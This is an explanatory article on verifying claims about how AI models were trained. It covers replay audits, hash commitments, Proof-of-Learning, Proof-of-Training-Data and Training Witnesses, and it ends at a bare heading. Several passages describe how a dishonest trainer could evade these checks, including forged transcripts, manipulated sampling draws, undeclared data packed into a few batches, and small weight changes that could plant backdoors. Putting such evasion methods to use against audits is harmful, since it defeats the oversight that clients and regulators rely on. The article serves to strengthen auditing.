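# Choosing the unit of verifiable computation for auditing AI training

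## What an audit of a training run checks, and the units it can check

In an audit of AI training, someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims about how a model was trained. The developer (the trainer, from here on) hands over records of the run, and the auditor tests them against the computation they describe. Several groups have reasons to want such audits. A client who pays another firm to adapt a language model cannot tell from the delivered model whether the agreed training took place. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists skipped updates, altered settings and fabricated logs among the possible frauds. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) calls for researchers to prove which data their published models learned from. Regulators increasingly identify high-impact models by the amount of computation used to train them, and *Zero knowledge verification for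 frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that these rules currently rely on self-reporting.

The obvious way to audit a training run is to repeat it and compare the results, but this costs as much as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing as all developers combined. Auditors therefore check pieces of the run. The unit they check can range from one multiplication to the whole run, and its size affects both the cost of the audit and what the auditor can conclude.

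### From one training step up to the run

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, stored in arrays called tensors. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each using one batch of text. In the forward pass, the model computes predictions for the batch, layer by layer, and a loss function measures how wrong they are. The backward pass works through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which describes how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimizer uses the gradients to compute new weights. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, so its state takes up twice as much space as the weights. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025), a protocol for settling disputes between trainers, counts the update of this optimizer state as part of the step, because nobody can recompute the next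 step without it.

The company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, so that outsiders could audit it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B* that a step in the main phase used about 4.7 million tokens (words or fragments of words), split into 288 micro-batches across 48 GPUs. The GPUs computed gradients on their own shares, then added them up over the network before the optimizer updated the weights. To replay even one step on a single device, an auditor has to work through the shares one after another and add the results in the order the cluster used.

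The trainer periodically saves a checkpoint. Most of it is the weights and the optimizer state, but Xia and colleagues also store the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, a replay can diverge from the original run even though the saved weights look plausible. The steps between one saved state and the next make up a segment, and the segments from the first weights to the last make up the run. Open-1B has a checkpoint every 100 steps, and at its batch size, 400 billion tokens take roughly 85,000 steps.

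### From the step down to a single multiplication

A step consists of work in layers, and a layer consists of operators such as matrix multiplication, softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) and normalization. Most of the work is matrix multiplications with simple element-by-element functions between them, according to *Hawkeye* (2026). Arun and colleagues treat the whole step as a graph whose nodes are operators, including those of the backward pass and the optimizer, and whose edges are the tensors that pass between them. The GPU executes operators by launching programs called kernels. The smallest unit is the multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiply-adds.

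| Unit | What it covers | What an auditor needs in order to redo one |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | One product added to a running sum | Three numbers |
| Kernel | One program launch on a GPU | Its input arrays and launch configuration |
| Operator | One tensor-level function | Its input tensors and settings |
| Layer | A block of operators | Its weights, the activations that enter it and, for the backward pass, the gradient from the layer above |
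| Training step | Forward pass, backward pass, update | The full state before the step, and the batch |
| Segment | The steps between two recorded states | The starting checkpoint and all batches in order |
| Run | All segments | The initial state, the full data order and all settings |

A run divides into segments, segments into steps, steps into operators, and operators into multiply-adds, but layers and kernels fit this hierarchy less neatly. Within a step, a layer runs once forward and once backward, with the rest of the network's work in between. A kernel may carry out one operator, part of an operator, or several operators fused together for speed, so a log of kernel launches will not match the model's list of operators line by line. The data centre is a larger unit than the run, since the same chips may also have worked on experiments, abandoned attempts and other models.

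### The claims an auditor may want to settle

The most direct claim an audit can check is that the trainer followed the declared procedure. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiable training" for evidence that the new weights came from running that procedure on the committed data, with the agreed architecture and settings.

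A second claim is that the trainer used only the declared data. Liu and Sharma distinguish checking whether a given sample entered training from checking whether it stayed out. The second check matters when, for example, a trainer claims never to have trained on a benchmark's questions. It is hard to show that no other data was used. Choi and colleagues concede that any audit using much less compute than the run will almost certainly miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in just a few data points. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

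Third, the trainer may claim to have used a specific amount of compute. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists total training compute first among the properties that monitoring could reveal. The number needs a careful definition because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

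Another claim is that the run produced this particular final model. This claim connects the records to the weights that people will use. Some proofs cover only the final weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one kind, which certifies that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed objective value on inputs the auditor chooses. The work required does not grow with the number of training steps, but such a proof does not show how the weights were produced. A record of the training path is vulnerable at its start, because a trainer could declare that the run began at the final weights. Choi and colleagues therefore ask for uniqueness (no second, false history can lead to the same model through honest training) as well as faithfulness (the auditor can detect checkpoints that the declared training could not have produced).

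The last claim is that the trainer trained nothing else. Unlike the other claims, it concerns all use of the trainer's chips, so checking the run that the trainer chose to disclose cannot establish it. Shavit proposes to show that no forbidden run took place partly by showing which runs did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes a similar approach, which it calls compute accounting and which requires all large-scale use of AI chips to be traceable to permitted activities.

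### Recording, rechecking and concluding

"The unit" of an audit can mean the unit the trainer records, the one the auditor rechecks, or the one the conclusion is about. A scheme can use a different unit for each. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes part of this distinction explicit by separating the capture of evidence from its evaluation.

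In Verde, trainers log coarse checkpoints. If two trainers who did the same job disagree about the result, they rerun the disputed stretch with finer records until they find the first step, and then the first operator, where their results differ. A referee recomputes only that operator, but the verdict covers the output of the whole job and depends on at least one of the trainers being honest. In Open-1B, the trainer publishes a hash for every step and a full checkpoint for every hundredth step. An auditor replays one step, and a conclusion about the whole run requires many auditors who together cover every step. So a reader cannot tell from the label "operator-level" or "step-level" alone how much of the run anyone has checked.

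### Commitments and Merkle trees

Records are of little use if the trainer can rewrite them after the auditor starts asking questions. A hash function, such as SHA-256, lets the auditor detect such changes. It turns data of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, even a small change gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. The trainer commits to a checkpoint by sending the auditor its hash. When the trainer later hands over the file, the auditor hashes it and checks that the two hashes match. Xia and colleagues also mix 256 random bits into each record before hashing, which stops outsiders from testing guesses about its contents.

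A Merkle tree lets the trainer commit to all of a run's many records with a single hash. The trainer hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record belongs under the root, the trainer reveals it together with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor checks that they hash to the root. The proof needs three extra hashes for eight records and twenty for a million. In Verde, the leaves of such a tree are the hashes of a single step's operators, so the referee can examine one operator without receiving the rest.

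A commitment prevents later changes to a record, but the record may be false, so the auditor still has to check it. Making the commitment also takes time. In Open-1B, hashing the state took about 6 seconds per step, on top of roughly 22 seconds for the step itself at the reported speeds. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this overhead by hashing on the GPU, but the example shows how the overhead grows as the recorded unit gets smaller.

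### Three ways of checking

Replay is the simplest method. The auditor loads the recorded starting state, runs the declared code on the declared batch and compares the result with the trainer's record. Replaying a piece of the run takes about as much computation as the original did, and the auditor normally has to see the weights and the data.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The trainer writes the computation as a system of equations and proves that a solution exists. Checking the proof takes far less work than producing it, which Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 to take at least ten thousand times as much work as the computation itself. The equations usually use whole numbers, so *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for instance, multiplies every entry of a tensor by a fixed scale and rounds down. Such a proof covers a fixed-point version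 of the arithmetic, whereas Peigné and colleagues propose to prove the floating-point operations that the GPU performed.

Hardware attestation takes its evidence from the machine that ran the program. A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, can sign a statement of which program it ran. Peng and colleagues rate the overhead as low and say the method relies on trust in the hardware vendor and platform. That trust is limited when the suspect owns the machine, because, as Shavit notes, someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. He therefore adds physical inspections for signs of tampering.

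### Why an honest replay can give different numbers

Replay can't simply test for equality, because two honest computations of the same training step often differ in their last digits. Computers store most numbers in training as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed count of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right gives 256, because 256 + 1 is 257, which rounds to 256 under the usual rule, and the same happens when the second 1 is added. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2, or 258, with no rounding. Longer formats make the discrepancy smaller but don't eliminate it.

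GPUs are fast because they split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. The split depends on the kernel, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that software libraries select kernels by rules that depend on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Repeated runs on one device typically agree, but two chip designs may use different kernels. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that the choice can change with batch size even on one chip, although any given kernel returns the same bits for the same configuration and inputs. Nvidia's matrix units also round internally in undocumented ways that vary between chip generations. Donaghy and colleagues add further causes: some hardware rounds once and other hardware twice when computing a × b + c, and different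 platforms draw different random numbers from the same seed.

These differences grow as training proceeds. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. An auditor who replayed an entire run on other hardware and compared only the final weights could therefore reject an honest trainer. Starting each replay from a recorded state keeps the drift from accumulating across units, which is a reason to prefer short units even when computing time is not a constraint.

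One response is to require bitwise reproducibility, so that record and replay must agree in every bit. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from determinism, which only means getting the same result on the same machine. They fix the order of every sum and make all supported hardware round the same way, which in their case takes about five times as much compute as optimized training. The other response is to allow a tolerance. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the replayed and recorded checkpoints, divide it by the average distance of the two from the starting checkpoint, and accept the segment if the ratio is below a threshold. This works on ordinary hardware, but it also accepts a deliberate deviation that keeps the ratio below the threshold.

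### How many units to check

Suppose k units of a run are bad and the auditor checks a randomly chosen fraction p of all units. Each bad unit goes unchecked with probability 1 − p, so the auditor misses all of them with probability about (1 − p)^k. Xia and colleagues give an example in which the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, so p is 0.05. If five steps are bad, the formula gives a 22.6 percent chance (1 − 0.95^5) of catching at least one. The exact chance is 22.8 percent, because the auditor never draws the same step twice. With ten bad steps the exact chance is 40.9 percent, and with one it is 5 percent.

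Under the formula, random checks are more likely to catch widespread cheating than rare cheating. In a run of 100,000 steps with 1,000 bad ones, checking 299 steps at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad step. If only ten steps are bad, checking the same number gives about a 3 percent chance. The formula also holds only if checking a bad unit always exposes it, and a generous tolerance can let a bad unit pass.

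Which units count as bad depends on the check. After one corrupted step, the later steps may all be correct computations from a corrupted state, so an auditor who checks them separately will find nothing wrong with them. Xia and colleagues instead replay from the last checkpoint up to the sampled step, and reject the run if any replay includes the corrupted step. If checkpoints are ten steps apart and the third step after one of them is corrupted, sampling any of eight steps will reveal it. In the 200-step example, this raises the chance of detection from 5 to about 34 percent, but the auditor has to replay an average of 5.5 steps per sample.

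All of this assumes that the trainer cannot predict the draw. A trainer who knew in advance which steps the auditor would pick could compute those honestly and cheat on the rest. The trainer must also commit to its records before the draw, because otherwise it could repair the ones that were picked. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer therefore commits to the endpoints of all segments before the sampling. If the draw depends only on the trainer's own records, the trainer could change a trivial detail, see which steps the new version selects, and repeat this until the draw misses all the bad steps. With five bad steps in the example above, 77 percent of draws miss them all, so one or two attempts would usually be enough. Xia and colleagues prevent this in their reference protocol by combining the hash of the sealed records with a random value that a public service publishes only after the auditor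 has acknowledged the seal.

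## Stretches between checkpoints: Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data

Trainers usually save checkpoints anyway, to resume an interrupted run or return to the best version of a model, so the segment between two checkpoints is a unit that takes little extra work to record. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) described the basic check. The trainer commits to its checkpoints and data with a hash tree, the auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints, and the trainer hands over the data that led from one to the other.

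*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) develops a full protocol of this kind and measures how closely honest replays agree. The protocol is meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it, and to let a firm that spreads its training over untrusted machines check the work each machine returns. In both cases the cheat wants credit for training without doing the work, so Jia and colleagues count a forgery as successful only if it takes less work than honest training. An auditor who enforces rules on training must also guard against a trainer who does as much work as honest training requires, or more, and lies about the data.

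### How Proof-of-Learning works

At every training step, the trainer logs which data points were in the batch, a hash of those data, and settings such as the learning rate. Every k steps it also saves the weights. After the run, it encrypts the log for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody else can copy the log and claim to have had it first.

The auditor first checks that the initial weights either come with their own proof, as when the trainer fine-tunes an existing model, or look like a random draw from the distribution the trainer declared. For a random start, the auditor applies a standard statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) to each layer. The test is quite sensitive to training. In the experiments, at least one layer failed after an average of seven training steps for one model and one step for the other, when both models were still barely better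 than guessing.

Next, the auditor measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints. In every epoch (one pass through the dataset), it selects the Q segments with the largest changes. For each segment, it checks the data against the logged hashes, loads the starting weights, runs the k steps and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones. If the distance exceeds a threshold δ for any segment, the auditor rejects the whole transcript.

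Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because genuine training tends to move the weights in small steps, so an invented transition is likely to stand out. They tested the rule on transcripts that joined the logs of two unrelated runs. At the join, the weights jumped about as far as the distance between two independently trained models, much further than in any genuine step. The experiment used single steps as segments and 200 epochs of 390 steps, so an auditor who replays the largest change in every epoch replays 200 steps and finds the join. An auditor who picked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of including it.

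### What the checkpoint interval costs

With E epochs of S steps each, the trainer stores E × S / k checkpoints and the auditor replays E × Q × k steps, or Q × k / S of the run. If the trainer doubles the interval k, it halves its storage and doubles the auditor's work. The auditor also needs the data for the segments it replays. Because it replays different batches in every epoch, the share of the dataset it needs grows quickly with the number of epochs. Jia and colleagues give the expected share as 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E. The table applies these formulas to their set-up of 200 epochs of 390 steps, with one segment checked per epoch.

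| Interval k | Checkpoints stored | Share of the run replayed | Share of the dataset the auditor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 78,000 | 0.26% | 40% |
| 13 steps | 6,000 | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| 39 steps | 2,000 | 10% | practically all |
| 390 steps (one epoch) | 200 | 100% | all |

In the last row, the trainer saves one checkpoint per epoch, which is common practice and which Jia and colleagues treat as requiring no extra storage. But each epoch then has only one segment, so an auditor who follows the rule replays the entire run. For an audit to take much less computation than retraining, the trainer must save more checkpoints than it otherwise would. The figures in the data column are better for large language models, which often see most of their data only once. With a single epoch, the share of the data the auditor receives equals the share of the training it replays.

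The storage formula counts only weights. Exact replay with the Adam optimizer would need about three times as much storage, because the trainer must also save the optimizer state. Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving the weights as 16-bit numbers, which they say introduces minimal error. They could not store hashes instead, because the auditor needs to measure the distance between the saved weights and the recomputed ones.

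### Why longer segments drift further

The threshold δ must be larger than the biggest difference that honest replays produce and smaller than the distance between two unrelated models. Jia and colleagues therefore express the replay error as a fraction of the distance between two separately trained models of the same architecture. On this scale, 1 means that the replay is as far from the recorded model as an unrelated model would be.

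"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" reports the error for two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50. For ResNet-20, replaying one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run from the same initial weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave an error of about 0.96. At that error, no threshold separates an honest trainer from an impostor, so an auditor who relies on a tolerance cannot use the whole run as the unit. The error for one-epoch segments stayed well below 1, which leaves room for a threshold, though it must be much higher than the one needed for single steps.

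Jia and colleagues explain the growth with a simple model in which every step adds a little independent noise from the hardware and its software libraries. The entropy of the training path, a measure of how many different paths are possible, then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the number of paths grows exponentially. But if each step only added an independent random error of 0.001, the total error would be roughly 0.28 after 78,000 steps (0.001 times the square root of 78,000). The observed error is more than three times as large, so later steps probably amplify earlier errors, since each gradient depends on weights that are already slightly off.

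PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the whole-run error for ResNet-20 to about 0.57, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for ResNet-50. Training ResNet-20 normally with a checkpoint every epoch gave a smaller error than training it with the deterministic settings over a whole run.

The trainer therefore wants long intervals between checkpoints, which save storage, while the auditor wants short ones, which reduce the work of checking and allow a tighter threshold. Someone also has to calibrate the threshold to the model, dataset, hardware and learning rate before the audit. Jia and colleagues suggest starting with the average size of a few training updates.

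### Forged transcripts, and what they say about the choice of segments

According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Zhang and colleagues in 2022 and Fang and colleagues in 2023 produced false transcripts that passed these checks, using little computation. Jia and colleagues had not ruled this out in their original security argument. They showed that several ways of forging a transcript fail or require too much computation, but for one important class they could only conjecture that forging takes at least as much computation as training.

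The auditor ranks segments by the size of their weight changes, which it reads from a record the trainer wrote. A trainer who knows this rule and the value of Q can make sure that the top-ranked segments are honest. Jia and colleagues recognized this problem and advised auditors to use a large Q, check some further updates at random, or test the model's performance periodically. The rule is still useful for finding a single large break, which a small random sample would almost certainly miss, but it can't be the only rule because it offers little protection against false segments that look ordinary.

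A longer segment needs a larger threshold δ, or honest trainers will fail, and a larger δ leaves more room for deliberate changes that pass as rounding error. Each replay starts from a recorded state, so the trainer gets the full tolerance again in every segment, and the protocol doesn't add up the deviations. *OVIG* similarly argues that distance checks in general become easier to exploit as the replayed intervals grow.

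Shorter segments alone do not solve this. In *OVIG*'s experiments, an attack optimized to stay within the accepted limits sometimes passed Proof-of-Learning even when the auditor replayed single steps. The check measures a single distance for the whole model, so it can miss a change concentrated in a few weights. These tests come from a paper that proposes a competing scheme, but the weakness is clear from the definition of the check.

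### Proof-of-Training-Data: a seed that depends on the data

In 2023, Choi and colleagues used the same kind of transcript to ask a more demanding question, namely which data produced a given model. Their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Data, must be secure against any trainer with realistic computing power, including one who uses more compute than the declared run would have needed. It restricts how the trainer starts the run, and the auditor then applies tests that take little compute to every segment and replays the few segments that need it.

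The restriction prevents the trainer from choosing the initial weights and the order of the data. Before training, the trainer hashes every data point, appends a 32-bit number of its own choice to the list of hashes, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public procedure turns the seed into the initial weights and a random order for the data, and the last points in that order become a validation set on which the trainer does not train. Anyone who has the hashes of the data can repeat the calculation. The 32-bit number lets the trainer run several experiments on one dataset with different seeds.

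Changing a single bit of one data point changes the seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of the data. A trainer who wants to fake a training history for an existing model must therefore fix the dataset before learning the initial weights and the data order. The trainer cannot pick a convenient starting point or tailor the data to particular intermediate weights. This constraint is much stricter than the statistical test in Proof-of-Learning, which many different starting points can pass.

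Choi and colleagues argue informally that a trainer would have to try far too many random seeds to find one where an honest run on the false dataset ends near the model it wants to explain. The b units in a hidden layer can be reordered in b! ways without changing what the network computes, and reordering the initial weights reorders the final weights in the same way. All of these starting points are equally likely, so a run is equally likely to end at any of the reordered models. If these models are far apart, a random start has only a tiny chance of ending near a particular one. That condition can fail, since in degenerate cases every start leads to the same weights, and the argument is not a proof.

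The method requires fixing the data order in advance, so Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during the run and the trainer can't hash them beforehand. If data arrive in a few large batches, the trainer can compute a new seed for each one.

### Testing for recent memorization

An auditor who can replay only a few segments needs other evidence about the rest. Choi and colleagues get it from the fact that, for a while, a model does better on data it has just seen than on comparable data it has never seen. They define the memorization of a data point as the average loss on the validation set minus the loss on that point. A positive value means the model predicts the point better than it predicts unseen data on average.

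For each segment, the auditor measures how much the model's memorization of data points increases between the checkpoint before and the checkpoint after. If the trainer used the declared data in that segment, the increase should be larger for those points than for data from other parts of the run. To test this, the auditor finds the median increase for training data in general and counts how many of the segment's declared points exceed it. If the declared order were false, each point would have an even chance of exceeding the median. With 20 points, for example, 15 or more would exceed it by chance about 2 percent of the time. Pooling these counts over all checkpoints gives strong evidence about the order of the data, even with only a few points per segment.

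A related calculation estimates how much of the declared data the trainer may have skipped. Skipped points should behave like validation data, since the model was trained on neither. The auditor finds the value that, for example, 10 percent of validation points fall below, and counts how many of the segment's points fall below it. If the trainer used all the data, there should be very few. If 0.5 percent of the segment's points do, the estimated upper limit for the skipped share is 0.5 / 10, or 5 percent. The estimate assumes that the trainer skipped points at random, and it can be slightly below the true share. A high estimate does not prove that the trainer skipped anything, so the auditor uses it to decide which segments to replay.

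The auditor also replays segments where the weights moved unusually far or the validation loss jumped, plus a few chosen at random. The random segments guard against a trainer who adds undeclared data throughout the run, which would make every segment longer than it should be, so none would stand out.

Every test except replay needs only forward passes, which take about a third of the computation of a training step on the same data. If the auditor samples 1 percent of the data, it computes losses for the segment's points at two checkpoints, for validation points, and for points from elsewhere in the run. These four passes over 1 percent of the data take about 1.3 percent of the original run's compute. Replaying just one of the main experiment's 18 segments would take another 5.6 percent, over four times as much as all the other tests together.

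### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's developers had released the exact order of the training data.

In GPT-2, average memorization of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint right after that segment and then declined. The pattern also appeared in a two-epoch run, and it vanished when the declared order was false. It was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training, the signal became faint in the smallest Pythia model but remained visible in the largest, even with 0.1 percent of the data. This is encouraging for larger models, although the largest Pythia model tested, with a billion weights, is small by present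 standards.

Further experiments simulated dishonest training. When a transcript switched from one run to another after the ninth checkpoint, the weights jumped and the model showed no trace of the earlier segments' data. Invented checkpoints also failed the memorization test. Other runs skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data, and the estimate distinguished even the 5 percent case from honest training.

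Added data are harder to find because the auditor cannot test for memorization of texts it does not know about. In an experiment that added 50 percent more web text to a segment, the memorization test showed nothing unusual. However, the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, which revealed the addition, and replay then confirmed it. Adding just 5 percent of computer code had a similar effect, because code differs so much from the declared text. If the trainer removes an equal amount of declared data to keep the movement normal, the estimate of skipped data should expose the removal.

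These are percentages of large segments. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so 5 percent is about 25 million. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each would make up 0.02 percent of a segment, far less than any amount tested. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors inserted through a small amount of data. It also misses changes to the weights that are small in total size, which can be enough to create a backdoor. Choi and colleagues leave open the possibility that a trainer might hide extra training by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it declares. Liu and Sharma consider the low detection rate for added data a basic weakness of this approach, since a model that has memorized all the declared data may still have learned from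 other data.

### What a passed segment shows

When a replay passes, the auditor knows that training on the declared data, in the declared order and with the declared settings, leads from the recorded starting state to within tolerance of the recorded end state. This is good evidence that the trainer followed the declared procedure in that segment. Passing a memorization test supports a weaker claim, that the model at that checkpoint had recently learned from much of the declared data.

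Under either result, the trainer could still have used a little more data or changed a few weights, as long as the effect stayed within the tolerance. A passed replay also doesn't show that the starting state was produced honestly. For segments that nobody replayed, the auditor has to rely on the low-compute tests or on the statistics of random sampling. The transcript doesn't cover what else the trainer's chips were doing, although Shavit has proposed using this kind of replay to match weight snapshots taken by the chips to a declared run.

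As with replay generally, the auditor has to see the weights and the data, and Proof-of-Training-Data also requires the training code. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could give the auditor only hashes at first, then supply the full files inside a secure computing cluster during the audit. Arun and colleagues, who propose a competing scheme, call both protocols heuristic and narrow in scope, and suggest that they may suit only low-value tasks. "Heuristic" is fair, since Choi and colleagues say that their strategies are not provably robust and present them as an opening proposal.

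*OVIG* reports that its optimized attack also bypassed Proof-of-Training-Data in at least one setting. Later designs kept the replay but changed how the auditor picks what to replay. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the auditor receives hashes of all the checkpoints, then uses secret randomness to choose segments. Its basic version also drops the tolerance and requires an exact match, so it needs bitwise reproducibility. Three schemes from 2026 replay randomly chosen pieces of a run after the trainer has committed to them: Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses, *OVIG*, and the protocol for scientific work in Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues' *SciCheck*.

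## Single updates and short segments, replayed at random: Training Witnesses, SciCheck and OVIG

Keeping a record of every training step takes few resources if the record contains only hashes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes such a ledger. After each step, the trainer records the step number, the documents in the batch, the model's scores on validation data and a commitment to the new weights. It then hashes this entry together with the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. Like any commitment, the chain does not stop the trainer from inventing entries, because the auditor never tests whether training on the listed batch turns the previous committed weights into the new ones.

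Training Witnesses, SciCheck and OVIG therefore also replay randomly chosen pieces of training. A replay requires the complete state at the start of the piece, which takes far more space than a hash. For a model with 2 billion weights, the weights and Adam's two averages take up about 24 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, so saving them at each of 100,000 steps would take 2.4 petabytes. Training Witnesses avoids storing these states by replaying single steps before their data leave the machine's memory. SciCheck and OVIG save full states only at the ends of segments.

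### The record of a single update

In the scheme by Liu and Sharma, a separate program runs beside the training code on the trainer's own machine. This attesting program writes a record of every update, decides at random whether to replay it, and carries out the replay. A record has up to five parts:

1. Before the step, the program records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the declared batch.
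2. After the step, it records the fingerprint of the new weights and the hash of the new optimizer state.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record and a number unique to the run, and converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. If the value is no higher than the checking rate, which was 0.01 in the main experiments, the program replays the step.
4. In a replay, the program restores the old state, runs the declared update on the declared batch, and compares the weight fingerprint and the whole optimizer state with the recorded step. It also picks one weight at random and writes both its trained and its replayed value into the record.
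5. If the trainer releases a checkpoint, the program adds a hash of the complete file and a sample of its weights, so that an auditor can later match the published model to its place in the chain.

To make step 4 possible, the program copies the optimizer state to the computer's main memory during the forward pass. If the random draw doesn't select that training step, the program discards the copy. It recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones.

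The draw depends on the trainer's own records, so the trainer could normally make small changes to them until no bad steps were selected. Liu and Sharma prevent this by adding a secret, single-use key to the hash. Only the attesting program has access to the key, so the trainer can neither predict nor repeat a draw. The auditor also allows only one attempt per run and counts an aborted run as a failure. Each step has its own independent draw, so the trainer cannot use past draws to predict later ones.

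The batch gets two hashes. An ordinary cryptographic hash goes into the draw, and a second set of hashes lets outsiders search the training data. For the second set, the program moves a window of L tokens along the text and computes one hash at each position. It treats the token numbers t₁ to t_L as the digits of a long number in some base a, and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime p:

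H = (t₁·a^(L−1) + t₂·a^(L−2) + … + t_L) mod p

To check whether a benchmark question was in the declared data, the auditor hashes the question in the same way and searches the records for matches. The search finds only exact wording, so it misses paraphrases, which have different hashes, and questions shorter than the window, which have none.

Finally, the program links the records in a signed chain. Each record carries the hash of the one before it, a signature, and the public key for checking the next signature. The program signs only one record with each secret key and derives the next key from a hash of the old one. Someone who stole the current key therefore could not recover an earlier key and use it to sign a replacement for an earlier record.

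### Why a hidden change has to be large

Hashing billions of weights at every step would slow training down, so the fingerprint covers a compressed version. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q that has far fewer columns, and hashes the product. If Q has l columns, this reduces each row of d weights to l numbers. Many different rows produce the same l numbers, so the fingerprint can miss a change in the weights.

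An improper change can leave the projection intact only if it alters many weights. If the trainer alters a row by δ, the projection stays the same only if δQ = 0. Q comes from random numbers, so any l of its rows are linearly independent, which means that no combination of l or fewer of them cancels out. A change that leaves the projection intact must therefore alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. With rows of 2,048 weights and 21 columns, that is at least 22 weights per row. The more weights a change alters, the more likely the random pick in step 4 is to hit one of them.

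The level of protection depends on the kind of cheating. Training on undeclared data changes most of the weights, and those changes aren't designed to evade the projection. Replaying the step will expose them, so each bad step has a 1 percent chance of being caught. The guarantee is much weaker against a trainer who designs changes that the projection misses. For such a change, Liu and Sharma prove only that the chance of detection per step is at least the checking rate times the smallest possible share of altered weights. With 22 altered weights in a model of a billion, this is 0.01 × 22 / 1,000,000,000, or about 2 in 10 billion. Even if the change touches every row of the model, the guaranteed chance is only about 1 in 10,000. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which GPUs do not perform. The evidence that the method catches targeted changes is therefore mainly experimental.

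### Detection and overhead up to 2 billion weights

In one set of experiments, Liu and Sharma replaced, added or removed training sequences, and the program replayed 1 percent of the steps. Detection rates closely matched those the sampling formula predicts. The program was almost certain to detect changes involving as much data as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. This was also true of added data, which the memorization test by Choi and colleagues cannot reliably detect.

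However, these experiments spread the altered sequences evenly over the run, which is the kind of cheating random checks catch best. A trainer would be harder to catch if they put all the undeclared data into a few batches. One of Open-1B's batches could hold more than 40 copies of a 100,000-token benchmark, and a trainer who used the benchmark in a single step would escape detection 99 times out of 100.

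Liu and Sharma also attacked the projection directly. Starting from a trained model with 100 million weights, they used an optimizer to change its outputs on one set of texts while preserving them on another, with a penalty for any change in the projection. In one variant, they restricted every update to changes that the projection should miss. All the resulting models they report still differed measurably from the original in the projection, and keeping the difference small made it much harder to change the targeted outputs without damaging the others. In a further test, they changed selected parts of the network, and the changes that escaped detection had almost no effect on the model's outputs. This is good evidence that one method of attack fails on a small model, though a cleverer attack may exist.

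The tests also count two projections as equal if they differ by less than a small tolerance, whereas the protocol compares hashes, which match only if every bit is identical. This difference could matter when an auditor recomputes a released model's fingerprint on different hardware, but it should not matter for replays on the trainer's machine, where Liu and Sharma found training to be repeatable bit for bit.

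For a model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two GPUs, the scheme took at most 1.19 times the normal running time and 1.11 times the GPU memory. Liu and Sharma also tested a model with 1.03 billion weights on one GPU and on two. For the 100-million-weight model, most of the extra time went into copying the optimizer state and writing the certificate. The overhead in a cluster of thousands of GPUs could be quite different. The auditor needs only one processor core and a fixed amount of memory to check the certificate, because it replays nothing.

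### An attesting program on the trainer's machine

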